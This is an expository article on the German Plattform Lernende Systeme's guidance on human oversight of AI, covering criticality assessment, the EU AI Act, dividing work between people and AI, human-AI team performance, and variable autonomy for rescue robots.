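# Plattform Lernende Systeme on human oversight and human-machine interaction

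## The platform and how it judges how much oversight an AI system needs

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence from research, business and civil society. According to the platform's *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives*, the federal research ministry launched it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering. The platform defines a learning system as a machine, robot or program that does tasks using models learned from data, without a person having programmed every step. Many of these systems keep learning while in use, so the results of a check made before release may no longer hold a year later. This makes human oversight more important. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand it well enough to judge it, and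 intervene or stop it.

The research minister and the president of acatech co-chair the platform's steering committee by virtue of their offices. Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert took over those posts in 2025 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025), and both took part in the committee's 17th meeting, in Berlin on 22 June 2026. Unpaid members of seven working groups write the papers. In its 2024/2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, the platform calls itself an independent broker. That description needs some qualification because a serving minister co-chairs the steering committee, which her ministry appointed (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

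The papers give advice that nobody is legally required to follow. A 2020 paper on work gives twelve criteria for dividing tasks between people and machines. A 2021 paper on robots in dangerous places describes variable autonomy, a degree of independence that can go up or down during a mission. A 2025 paper on explainable AI covers how to make a system's results understandable to different groups. In October 2026 the network released a paper on getting different makes of robot to work together. *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026), a notice from the German science press service idw, summarises it.

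All of this guidance presupposes an earlier decision, about how much supervision a particular use of AI needs in the first place.

### Criticality

The platform judges how much regulation and oversight an AI system needs by its criticality, meaning how much harm it could do in a given use. Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and a dozen colleagues worked out the idea in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (November 2021). They were responding to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a law that would sort AI systems into four risk classes, from "unacceptable" (banned) to "minimal" (no requirements). For the high-risk class, the Commission listed whole areas of use, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and gave criteria for adding further systems within those areas.

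Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, and her colleagues liked the risk-based approach but not the list. They wanted each system to be assessed in the setting where people would use it, because the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. In acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), Heesen gave the example of AI that detects hate speech. It looks fairly unobjectionable, but a totalitarian state could use the same program to find and eliminate criticism of itself. The danger depends on who runs the program and what happens to the people it flags.

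The white paper oddly excludes deliberate forbidden uses, misuse for illegal purposes, and military applications. In the example, a state that has outlawed dissent is using the detector legally, so the case counts, but a company that illegally used it to spy on union organisers would presumably fall outside the assessment. That exclusion is hard to justify for someone deciding how closely to watch a system, since a supervisor should look out for foreseeable misuse.

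The criteria fall into two dimensions. One is the possibility and extent of harm to human life and other important legal interests, which the authors split into severity and likelihood. The other is how much freedom of action people keep. The English summary, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel's *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, sets the Commission's criteria beside the proposed additions:

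| | In the Commission's proposal | Added by Heesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Harm already caused or risked; extent of its impact; likelihood of harming many people; likelihood of causing more than one of the defined harms | Harm to society as well as to individuals; immaterial as well as material harm |
| Likelihood of harm | Number of users | How often they use the system; how long a threatening situation lasts; how well users can control it, given the system's connections to others |
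| Freedom of action | Dependence on the result; vulnerability; reversibility; legal remedies; protection under existing EU law | Ability to opt out or change settings; ability to make a real decision; choice of providers |

Severity is the least settled part. Heesen and colleagues point out that harm to society can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals, because effects can amplify one another. But they don't say how to weigh, for example, a wrecked machine against a breach of privacy, and they leave that to a public debate that would have to include everyone affected.

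Likelihood is also hard to judge, because usually nobody knows a learning system's failure rate in advance. The platform therefore looks at how widely and how often a system is used, since more use gives it more chances to do harm. It then considers how long a threatening situation would last and whether the user could end or contain it. Containment is harder when systems are connected. If one system passes a misjudgement to others, they may act on false information, and the first system's user can do little about it. This criterion remains relevant to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step work with some independence. The platform's 2026 white paper on agents comes with a similar warning that errors can grow along a chain of processes, according to idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026).

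Freedom of action depends on what people can do in practice. An opt-out does not help much if users lack the information to make a considered choice, or if a monopoly or a government rule leaves them no alternative. It also matters whether the system acts or only advises. Software that recommends selling a share leaves the decision to the owner, while a high-frequency trading system buys and sells too fast for anyone to step in. Another factor is whether a mistake can be undone. A customer can send back a wrong online order, but if a fault in a car's AI kills someone, engineers can only improve the system for future drivers.

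### How the criteria combine

The greater the possible harm and the smaller the freedom of action, the higher the criticality, and with it the need for regulation.

Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, the same lead authors, had already warned against treating the assessment as a formula in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a 2020 white paper on certifying AI. They described it as a weighing-up of different factors. A system that endangers lives stays highly critical even if users have plenty of ways to intervene. Autonomy alone does not determine criticality either. A robot vacuum cleaner running unsupervised in an empty flat raises no concern unless it collects data about the household and sends it to the manufacturer. A well-secured robot that allows little intervention may even be safer than a less autonomous one doing the same job. Connections to other systems can also lower criticality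 if their safeguards cover the AI's output.

The 2021 paper adds that assessors should start with a system's components, give each risk factor a level, and treat any combination of two or more AI systems as a new system that needs its own assessment. It doesn't state where one level ends and the next begins, so two careful people could follow the method and reach different results. The paper acknowledges that concrete categories can be defined only to a very limited extent for now.

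The closest thing to a scale is a series of examples in the certification paper. Spam filters and plagiarism checkers need no certification. An algorithm that allocates university places should be certified, and a state body should certify credit scoring by companies with great market power. Self-driving cars on public roads need official approval. The state might restrict or ban remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Heesen and colleagues want certifiers to repeat the process regularly for systems that keep learning.

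They also say that where the state makes regulation compulsory, it should assess criticality itself or decide who will, and that companies or developers should do it everywhere else. This is a weakness, because a firm with an interest in a low rating would then do the rating in the cases where no authority is checking.

### Why a rating is not enough

The white paper's subtitle calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block for trustworthiness. Part of the reason is a limit of hazard analysis, which engineers in safety-critical fields use to trace how a failure could lead to an accident and how bad that accident would be. Werner Damm, a computer scientist at Oldenburg and co-author of the paper, explains that qualitative hazard analysis works for learning systems but quantitative analysis doesn't, because there is no reliable way to determine how often a learning system will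 misclassify something. A criticality rating therefore rests partly on suspected or feared harms whose frequency hasn't been measured.

The system and its surroundings keep changing after the rating, so Heesen and colleagues also want measures that take effect during and after use: monitoring, clear liability, and complaint procedures that are quick and easy for ordinary people to use. They stress that someone has to set these up beforehand, because a person who suffers discrimination by an algorithm can hardly build a complaints system on their own.

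Peter Dabrock, an ethicist at Erlangen-Nuremberg and also a co-author, goes further in an interview in the same paper. If both the system's learning and its context determine criticality, he argues, regulators can either check so tightly that they hold back innovation or rely mainly on liability and consumer protection afterwards. In the second case, he doubts that criticality adds much beyond a first look at technical robustness. He also fears that certificates based on criticality would create a false sense of security, to the detriment of the people whose data the systems process.

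That is a strong argument against treating a criticality rating as a seal of approval. It seems weaker against using criticality to decide how closely to watch a system, because a supervisor can revise that decision whenever the system's use changes.

Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon, also an author, proposes that every AI system have an emergency stop and let people opt out, whatever its criticality. Where criticality is higher, people should have more options, and these must take effect immediately. He advises against automatic decision-making where a single provider has a monopoly and wrong judgements could together do great damage. The emergency stop and opt-out translate more directly into a rule for oversight than anything else in the white paper, because they do not depend on getting the rating right.

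### Who answers for harm

The Commission's proposal would have made one clearly identifiable company legally responsible for the finished product. Heesen and colleagues wanted a more finely graded approach, based on who can best assess a risk, bear it and, if possible, remove it. The answer depends on which parties are dealing with each other.

The platform holds that contract law should generally decide who is responsible between businesses, so a supplier can pass responsibility to the company that uses the system. It makes exceptions for areas where more is at stake than the two parties' money: hiring and other decisions that must not discriminate, medical and similar uses that affect people's bodies, and critical infrastructure such as energy and water. Even outside those areas, the arrangement makes sense only if the buyer gets enough information to supervise the system.

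The platform argues that companies should not be able to shift all responsibility onto consumers. Regulators would decide case by case, considering whether a person knows that an AI system is making the decision and can avoid it. For example, the owner of a smart fridge that reorders groceries should have to allow this explicitly, ideally within a limit on quantity or price, or approve each order. Where criticality is high, for instance because a decision could injure someone physically or psychologically, the platform would consider restricting freedom of contract and leaving responsibility with the manufacturer. Users would still be responsible for gross negligence or criminal behaviour.

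The strictest requirements apply to public authorities, which should be able to explain their AI-supported decisions at any time and bear full responsibility under public law for unjustified discrimination or other harm. The stated reason is that the state, unlike a private seller, owes the population a justification for what it does.

### Fixed classes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the approach that the platform had criticised. It bans some practices and classifies other systems as high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products or if their use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

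Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

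These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is embedded in regulated products or serves as a safety component of them, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

The main argument for fixed classes is that they are predictable. A start-up that wants to sell software for screening job applicants can see that employment is on the list and budget for the obligations before it writes any code. Its competitors face the same rules. Under the platform's approach, the start-up would have to work through more than a dozen criteria without thresholds, and it couldn't be sure the authorities would agree with the result.

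However, a list can miss dangerous uses that nobody thought of and include harmless ones. Article 6 reduces the second problem by letting a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception.

The two approaches are also closer than the 2021 argument suggests. Annex III lists uses rather than technologies, so it already takes context into account, though the EU's lawmakers have judged that context once for everyone. In the certification paper, Heesen and colleagues themselves wanted the state to define highly critical areas of use, which would amount to a list of some kind. The remaining dispute is over who judges the context and how often.

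The fixed list seems better for deciding whether the law should impose duties at all, because the platform's criteria have no thresholds. But Article 14 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, so deciding how much oversight a system needs still takes the case-by-case judgement that the platform asked for. A bank that scores borrowers and a utility that relies on AI to keep its water supply safe may both be running high-risk systems, but Annex III does not specify how many people should be watching or how quickly they need to be able to step in. The bank and the utility can start by asking whether a mistake is reversible, how long it would last and where it would spread.

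## Dividing work and decisions between people and AI in the workplace

Once a company has an idea of how much harm a system could do, it has to decide which tasks the system takes over and which stay with people. The platform's main guidance on this comes from Norbert Huchler and ten co-authors in *Kriterien für die Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion bei KI* (June 2020), a white paper with twelve criteria for AI at work. Huchler is a sociologist of work at ISF Munich, a social research institute. His co-authors came from universities and research institutes, the robot maker KUKA, the service union ver.di, the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) and ifaa, a research institute close to the metal industry's employers' associations. They wrote for developers and for the people who introduce AI in companies, and sorted their criteria into four clusters:

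| Cluster | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Protection of the individual | 1. Safety and health; 2. Data protection and responsible recording of performance; 3. Sensitivity to diversity and freedom from discrimination |
| Trustworthiness | 4. Quality of the available data; 5. Transparency, explainability and consistency; 6. Responsibility, liability and trust in the system |
| Sensible division of labour | 7. Appropriateness, relief and support; 8. Action ownership and situational control; 9. Adaptivity, fault tolerance and customisation |
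| Good working conditions | 10. Scope for action and rich work; 11. Support for learning and experience; 12. Communication, collaboration and social ties |

Criteria 8 and 6 matter most for oversight because they cover who is acting at a given moment and who is accountable for the result.

### People and machines as complements

The list is based on the idea that people and machines should complement each other. Huchler and colleagues expect people to be better at acting on incomplete or contradictory information, combining expert knowledge with experience, and interpreting information in its social setting. In 2020, they saw AI as dependent on its data, weak at understanding cause and effect, and at risk of circular reasoning. They wanted designers to connect the machine to human work at the points where people are strong.

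This requires "complementary adaptivity". A system with only "assimilative adaptivity" translates whatever happens around it into its own logic, while a complementary system also changes how it works to suit its users. Suppose a mechanic notices that a pump sounds wrong. An assimilative maintenance system would make the mechanic pick an existing fault code, and the observation would be lost if none fitted. A complementary system would accept the remark and learn to take such remarks into account when scheduling inspections. The paper acknowledges that this is demanding for designers, who would have to allow for uses they can't foresee.

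A system that keeps adjusting to its users is also harder to oversee because it is less predictable. Under criterion 6, people can control a system only if they can estimate what it will do next. The white paper recommends both adaptability and predictability without explaining how to reconcile them.

### Who is acting and who is in control

Criterion 8 distinguishes action ownership from situational control. Action ownership (*Handlungsträgerschaft*) is about whether a person or a machine is carrying out a task at a given moment. Situational control (*Situationskontrolle*) is about who starts actions and coordinates the interaction. A warehouse worker who takes goods off the shelves has action ownership, but if software in a headset dictates the next item, the route and the pace, the software has situational control. Huchler's short English summary, *Criteria for Human-Machine Interaction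 with AI*, translates *Handlungsträgerschaft* as "Ownership of the company", so its readers could easily miss the distinction.

Humane work design has traditionally demanded that nobody have to fit their actions to a machine. Huchler and colleagues accept that interactive AI can't fully meet this demand, because designers build some of the control into the system, which may then prompt or even compel users to act in a certain way. They therefore ask that people be able to tell at any moment who is contributing what to a shared process, who controls each part of it, and how the parts fit together.

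Both the person and the AI system should also be able to start a handover, under rules that the designers and the company set in advance. The white paper lists three occasions for a handover, which are when the system is overwhelmed, when the person wants to intervene, and when the person asks for help. The first is the hardest to get right because the system has to detect that it can't handle the task, and it won't start a handover if it makes a mistake with high confidence. The white paper also doesn't specify how long a handover may take or what happens if nobody is ready to accept it, which is a bigger problem for a robot in a burning building than for a system in an office.

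They justify the criterion partly by job satisfaction. They write that experience with people who work alongside robots suggests employees want to feel effective, and that giving them plenty of control can prevent discontent, but they cite no study for this. Their other reason, that nobody can sensibly assign responsibility without first knowing who was acting, is more convincing.

### Responsibility follows control

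Under Criterion 6, a company or an employee can take responsibility for a learning system only if they understand it and can control it. Huchler and colleagues want designers to specify what information, resources and skills users need. Users must be able to follow the rules and standards of their own work and to stop an interaction if necessary. The design must also let someone trace the input, processing and output afterwards to find the cause of a problem.

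An insurance clerk might have ten seconds to sign off each of an AI's recommendations on claims, and see nothing but the recommendation. Criterion 6 implies that this clerk can't be responsible for much more than pressing the button. The insurer chose the software and set the pace, so it controls far more of what happens. To shift responsibility onto the clerk, the insurer would have to give up some of that control by providing the case file, training, time to read and permission to reject recommendations.

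This protects employees from taking the blame for decisions they couldn't influence. But the criterion doesn't define how much control is enough, so the clerk and the insurer could still disagree about whether two minutes per claim would do.

### A customer-service chatbot

Huchler also developed HAI-MMI ("Humanizing Men-Machine-Interaction with AI"), a set of questions and quality levels, based partly on the platform's criteria, that a team can use to reflect on a design. Porschen-Hueck (2023), in *Gute Digitalisierung von Interaktionsarbeit*, describes how a mid-sized business software company used HAI-MMI while developing a chatbot. The company was switching from selling through partners to serving end customers itself through a platform, and it was short of staff to do so.

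The project began with interviews in which employees who deal with customers described their work and what interrupts it. Workshops then turned the results into six functions for the chatbot: answering standard questions and forwarding others, giving direct answers, checking back with a colleague, making appointments, advising on products, and small talk. Employees insisted that people should continue to give individual advice. While the work was still going on, the developers, the affected employees and some test users discussed the plans using HAI-MMI's five quality levels: coordination, division of labour, learning, adaptivity and empowerment.

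At the coordination level, for example, the tool gives a poor rating to a system that only processes jobs in the background. A system that lets people call up functions but doesn't offer solutions to fit the situation rates a little better. The best rating goes to a system that offers tasks it could take on, with person and machine openly settling who steers and who decides as they work. The rating is lower if designers fix these roles in advance, and poor if the person is only there to prevent or correct errors, or to take responsibility.

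Much human oversight fits that last case. HAI-MMI would give one of its lowest ratings to a job that consists only of watching an AI and answering for its mistakes, even though the arrangement may look like a safeguard. Criterion 11 in the white paper suggests a reason for concern beyond job quality: when AI takes over tasks, people have fewer chances to gain the experience they need to judge it.

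The discussions changed the plans in several places. The chatbot was going to book customer appointments straight into employees' calendars. This would save employees some work, but they could only react to the bookings, so the group wanted something more interactive. Everyone liked the plan to pass the chat history to the adviser who takes over. After feedback from employees, the developers concluded that the chatbot should also use that history to suggest advice, which the adviser could weigh and develop.

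The team also worked out when the chatbot should hand over a conversation. It distinguished cases where the chatbot doesn't understand the customer's words from cases where it doesn't know how to continue. Enquiries that reach the wrong place should go to the right department. If the chatbot can't help, it should e-mail an employee a link to the chat or enter an appointment, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The appointment option brought back the automatic booking that employees had criticised. Porschen-Hueck treats it as a trade-off in which employees do less coordination work but someone else fills their calendars.

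These rules make criterion 8 specific enough to program, at least for failures the chatbot can detect. For confident wrong answers, Porschen-Hueck recommends a correction procedure and monitoring for signs of a poor fit, such as an answer that repeatedly leads to follow-up questions.

The project's effect on employees and customers is less clear. The company kept the chatbot simple and sorted its features into a basic version and later extensions. The developers thought HAI-MMI's levels and criteria could be used to evaluate a beta version, but they left that test, and feedback from real customers, until after the project ended. Porschen-Hueck works at the same institute as Huchler, ISF Munich. The case is decent evidence that the questions can change a design, but it doesn't yet show that the resulting chatbot is better.

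### Employees and works councils

The researchers set up the chatbot project to involve employees. The platform's paper *Einführung von KI-Systemen in Unternehmen* (2020) recommends that companies in general do the same when introducing AI systems. Its lead authors are Sascha Stowasser of ifaa, an institute on the employers' side, and Oliver Suchy of the DGB, the German trade union confederation.

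Plattform Lernende Systeme divides the introduction of AI into four phases: setting goals and assessing consequences, planning and design, preparation and implementation, and evaluation and adjustment. It says employees and the works council, an elected employee body with legal rights of co-determination, should take part from the first phase, when the purpose of the system is still open. It also recommends that companies run pilots before a general rollout. The effort can vary with the system. For example, a quality-control camera that collects no personal data needs less discussion than a robot that works alongside people and uses data about them.

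Stowasser and Suchy point out that a learning system may act more autonomously as it learns from repeated interactions, which can shift action ownership. An agreement about who does what could therefore go out of date without anyone deciding to change it. They suggest "living agreements" that both sides revise regularly, and a permanent AI council with equal representation. They also identify a gap in co-determination in 2020. Works councils had a say over technology that could monitor behaviour or performance, but lawmakers had not designed that right for AI predictions about employees.

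Plattform Lernende Systeme gives the example of Elabo, a manufacturer of workstations and test systems with about 185 employees, which worked with a start-up to develop an AI assistant for assembly workers. The works council used its rights to find out what personal data the assistant would collect and what the company would do with them. After several meetings with developers and workers, the works council and the company reached a works agreement, which an expert from the union IG Metall reviewed. The developers then built the system to comply with the agreement.

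Employees had a say here before the software existed, as the guidance recommends, but the agreement dealt mainly with data protection. Huchler (2023) later argued that concentrating on privacy, transparency and performance monitoring isn't enough, because an AI tool also structures in advance how people use it. An assistant can comply with every data rule and still set the order and pace of someone's work. A works agreement on handovers would have to cover that too. Deutsche Telekom's internal AI guidelines, another example in the paper, come closer to criterion 6 because they define who is responsible for which AI system and function.

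### When the criteria conflict

The twelve criteria have no weights, thresholds or order of priority, although they can conflict. Relieving people of tasks (criterion 7) can take away work they found interesting (criterion 10). Software that tailors training to each employee (criterion 11) needs personal data, which should be kept to a minimum under criterion 2. Huchler and colleagues mention the second conflict and think suitable rules and design can resolve it.

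They leave the rest open because each use needs its own specification, which depends partly on the system's autonomy and criticality. The people involved should then negotiate their conflicts within existing law. Krings (2024) argues similarly, in a journal article on introducing AI at work, that everyone affected should jointly define what "human-centred" means in their own setting.

This argument has some merit, since a fixed ranking that suits a hospital ward might make no sense in a warehouse. The group's membership probably mattered too. Huchler (2021), in *Vorstellung des Whitepapers „Kompetenzen für KI“ der Plattform Lernende Systeme (BMBF)*, calls the criteria and the change-management paper attempts to reconcile the interests of employees and companies. Unions and employers can agree much more easily that privacy and relief from drudgery both matter than on which comes first. But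 the result then depends on bargaining power. Employees without a works council can cite the list, but beyond what the law already guarantees, they can't use it to establish when an employer has fallen short.

Huchler and colleagues planned two companion parts that might have helped. One was a template for rating the quality and intensity of the whole interaction. The other was an impact assessment that would start with the individual workplace and widen to the company and then society. HAI-MMI's quality levels partly serve the template's purpose, because they rank some designs above others. The impact assessment doesn't seem to have appeared as a finished tool. Stowasser and Suchy list what a company should look at, including health, job prospects and employees' room for manoeuvre, but give no method for rating it.

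### Do people and AI do better together?

The white paper assumes that a good division of labour will bring out the strengths of both people and AI. With existing systems, however, people working with AI usually haven't outperformed the better of the two working alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. As reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Similarly, in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it had a median score of 76%. Physicians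 without access had a median of 74%, which was not significantly different from the score of those with access.

A more recent experiment, reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), had a better outcome. It compared three ways of managing stock, all starting from the recommendations of a conventional optimisation algorithm: a person made the decisions, a language model made them, or the language model worked between the algorithm and a person, who made the final decision. Demand and deliveries were the same in each case. Across three scenarios, the team of person and model averaged a score of 0.5338, compared with 0.4842 for the better of the other two arrangements, a gain of about 10% (one-sided p = 0.0001). Everyone in the team knew who would decide, as criterion 8 requires. The roles were also fixed in advance, which would lower the team's rating under HAI-MMI, but it still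 did well. The gain is an average, so some participants may have done worse than the model alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, help explain why results differ so much. They look at whether the person's judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision are each right or wrong. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, the team can gain or lose accuracy only where they disagree. To beat the AI alone, people must then correct more of its errors than they introduce by overruling its right answers.

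Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. Both are right on 74, only the AI on 16, only the doctor on 6, and neither on 4. If the doctor overrules the AI on 5 of the 6 scans where only the doctor is right, and on 3 of the 16 where only the AI is right, the team gets 92 right, 2 more than the AI alone. If the doctor wrongly overrules the AI on 7 scans instead of 3, the team gets 88, which is worse than the AI alone. Always picking the better answer would give 96, because both are wrong on the other 4.

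The example also shows why it helps if people and AI make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves that a team can't beat its better member once their errors are too closely correlated. The paper suggests this may be why only 30% of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis found a joint advantage, but it infers the correlation in those studies rather than measuring it.

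In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which users may stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are, and the advantage of combining the two disappears. This is a problem for the white paper's list of human strengths, which dates from 2020, because as AI gets better, people may be able to improve on its answers in fewer cases. Campagner and colleagues also cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues, under which a team generally can't outperform both members if it combines their answers based only on each member's overall accuracy. A handover rule therefore needs some sign that the answer in the individual case is doubtful.

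A company can check whether its employees improve on the AI's answers by recording each employee's judgement before the AI's answer appears, then the AI's answer, the final decision and, once known, the correct answer. Most of this extends the records that criterion 6 already calls for. If employees change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones, their review is lowering accuracy. The company may still want someone who can stop the system and answer to the people it affects, but it should give that person the time and authority to do so and not rely on them to catch routine errors.

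## Setting a system's autonomy during dangerous missions

When a robot searches a collapsed building, people can't settle in advance what it will do on its own, as they usually can in an office, because the ground may change from one room to the next and affect how well the robot copes. In *Kompetent im Einsatz* (January 2021), Jürgen Beyerer and four colleagues therefore propose variable autonomy, which either the robot or a person can adjust during the mission. Beyerer, a computer scientist in Karlsruhe, led the platform's working group on environments hostile to life, such as space, the deep sea and disaster areas. The group considered only civil uses.

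### Why the level can't be fixed in advance

The white paper's rule is "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary". One reason is safety, since nobody has to enter the danger zone for a job that a robot can finish alone. The other is limited human attention. Several robots can search a large unstable building faster than one, but one operator can closely supervise only a few, and can steer even fewer by remote control (teleoperation). If the robots alert the operator only when they are stuck, the same person can run more of them.

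Beyerer and colleagues make the rule conditional on people first settling the ethical and legal questions, and the answers help determine what counts as "possible" and "necessary". A robot that could technically choose whom to rescue first may therefore still not be allowed to. This makes the rule more cautious than it would be alone, when it seems to favour autonomy wherever the technology allows it. It also makes the rule less informative, because most of the difficulty is now in deciding what is "possible" and "necessary".

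Engineers usually describe autonomy in levels. For cars, the scale runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the vehicle does. Manufacturers typically choose one level during design, or two or three that users can switch between. This approach suits roads and factories, where rules and human control keep conditions fairly regular, but in a disaster area a robot may have no usable map and may face one-off events.

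The autonomy a system needs also depends on its communication link. In space, a delay of milliseconds permits every mode, including direct control with touch feedback. As the delay grows, direct control becomes impractical, and with a delay of hours, only full autonomy is possible. An uncabled robot on the seabed may have hardly any link, so it needs broad abilities. A rescue robot with firefighters nearby can be useful even if it handles only a few well-defined parts of the operation.

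### From task to request for help

The proposed workflow begins when a person gives the robot a task. The robot has to relate the task to its models of the surroundings and to known actions. In some cases, it must also check that the person is authorised to give the order. It then checks whether the task is permitted and whether it has the necessary abilities. The English summary, Beyerer's *Competent in use*, calls this step a "feasibility check", which leaves out the question of permission. For example, a drone may be able to film inside people's homes but not be allowed to.

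Next, the robot plans the task and checks whether it can carry out each step without help. While acting, it compares the situation with the plan, and afterwards it compares the result with the goal. If any check fails, it asks for help and suggests a degree of autonomy, and the person chooses. The person can also step in without being asked.

Where a check fails shows what kind of help the robot needs. If it can't interpret "search the east wing", someone can rephrase the order. If it is stuck in a doorway, someone may have to steer it out. The workplace criteria only list situations that call for a handover, whereas this workflow also specifies what a system must compare to detect them.

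Beyerer and colleagues call four components indispensable:

- a running check of whether the system is competent to do its current task;
- a running check for ethically problematic situations or decisions;
- a running check for situations that raise legal questions;
- a component that gives the supervisor situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, so that they can take over at short notice.

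Plattform Lernende Systeme's example of an ethical problem is a rescue robot that finds several people who need help but can't carry them all. The robot must identify this as an ethical choice and alert the mission's commanders, who decide by recognised criteria. The situation also raises the system's criticality mid-mission, so a rating from the planning stage may now be too low. Legal problems could concern privacy, property or liability.

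The ethical check may be the hardest to build. If the robot's camera misses the second casualty, the robot will not detect the dilemma and so cannot report it. The white paper acknowledges that automatic recognition needs thorough research, and that most of the proposed components went beyond the state of the art in 2021. Systems could perform well in particular scenarios, but had no built-in way of monitoring their own competence. The paper was therefore as much a research agenda as advice that a fire brigade could follow.

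### What goes into the competence analysis

The competence analysis determines whether the system is able and permitted to do its current task alone. It compares the abilities the task requires with those the system has, and then considers which actions are open to the system and which restrictions, including rules, apply. For example, a rover that is good at exploring unknown terrain may get stuck in sand. It still has the ability to explore but no real options left, so someone has to steer it.

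The white paper describes the result as a weighted function of these factors, but gives no weights. It also suggests optionally comparing whether the person or the system is better at the current task, based on lists of human and machine strengths that go back to Paul Fitts in 1951. Such lists are a weak basis for this, because people's generally better perception doesn't help much if the person is looking at a blurred video of a dark stairwell.

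The result points to one of nine modes, adapted from a 2014 scale by the robotics researchers Beer, Fisk and Rogers. From least to most autonomous, they are:

1. full teleoperation
2. assisted teleoperation
3. step-by-step execution
4. decision support
5. shared control, with the person taking the initiative
6. shared control, with the robot taking the initiative
7. control of execution
8. control of the overall process
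9. full autonomy

The commands become more abstract along the way, from control signals to scripts, subtasks and finally goals.

The nine modes are slightly at odds with the white paper's argument for continuous degrees of autonomy, although the authors say that a continuum always contains the discrete levels. A supervisor probably benefits more from a few named modes, because they need to know who is doing what. The more important change is that the mode can switch during the mission.

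### A worked example

The white paper describes a reconnaissance robot that crosses open ground and then reaches collapsed buildings, where it is less competent and needs more support. Invented numbers can illustrate how a competence analysis could handle this. Suppose success earns 10 points, losing the robot subtracts 50, and using a supervisor's attention subtracts 3. Every attempt ends in success or loss. On open ground, the robot succeeds alone with a probability of 0.97, so acting alone is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 = 8.2 points.

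| Situation | Chance of success alone | Chance with help | Value alone | Value with help | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.97 | 0.99 | 8.2 | 6.4 | Act alone |
| Rubble, good link | 0.90 | 0.97 | 4.0 | 5.2 | Ask for help |
| Rubble, delayed link | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 2.2 | Act alone |

A success adds 10 points and a loss subtracts 50, so turning a loss into a success improves the score by 60 points. Help that subtracts 3 points is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. It does so in rubble with a good link, where the chance rises by 7 percentage points, but not in the other two cases, where it rises by 2.

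Beyerer and colleagues point out that if delay or low bandwidth prevents useful intervention, it can be better to keep the robot's autonomy high even though the person is more competent. The last row illustrates this.

The missing weights strongly affect when the robot should ask for help. If a failure could also lead to a casualty's death and the team sets the loss at 500 instead of 50, help is worth having whenever it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The robot should then ask in all three situations. The white paper doesn't say who must choose that number before the mission.

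How accurately the robot estimates its own ability matters just as much. If it puts its chance of success in rubble at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.90, help appears to add only 2 percentage points, so the robot carries on alone and the supervisor gets no warning.

### Who has the final decision?

The white paper gives a person the final decision in cases of doubt. That person defines the mission, can intervene at any time and bears the responsibility, so they need to be ethically competent and good at solving problems. The white paper concedes that a more intelligent machine could in principle supervise the robot, with harder decisions moving up a hierarchy. It still calls for a person at the top, because no machine is competent enough for that role and there is no ethical and legal framework for a machine to take it on.

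Both reasons reflect a 2021 perspective, and the first could stop applying as AI improves. The second is more durable, because making a machine more capable doesn't settle who is liable for its mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is that people cannot intervene in some of the settings the white paper itself covers. Nobody can overrule a seabed robot that has no link to the surface, so people have to decide before launch what its task is, which actions are forbidden and under what conditions it should turn back.

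Philosophers discuss this problem as one of meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. It means that people must be able to influence a system's actions effectively and answer for them, not just be formally in charge. The 2021 white paper doesn't use the term, but many of its requirements are similar.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

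By this standard, the seabed robot can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it, provided that it turns back when its operators would want it to and at least one of them understood the robot they were sending down. A stop button would not be enough if the operator had no idea what the robot was doing. This standard seems to fit the platform's cases better than the idea of a final decision, which implies that someone is always there to make it.

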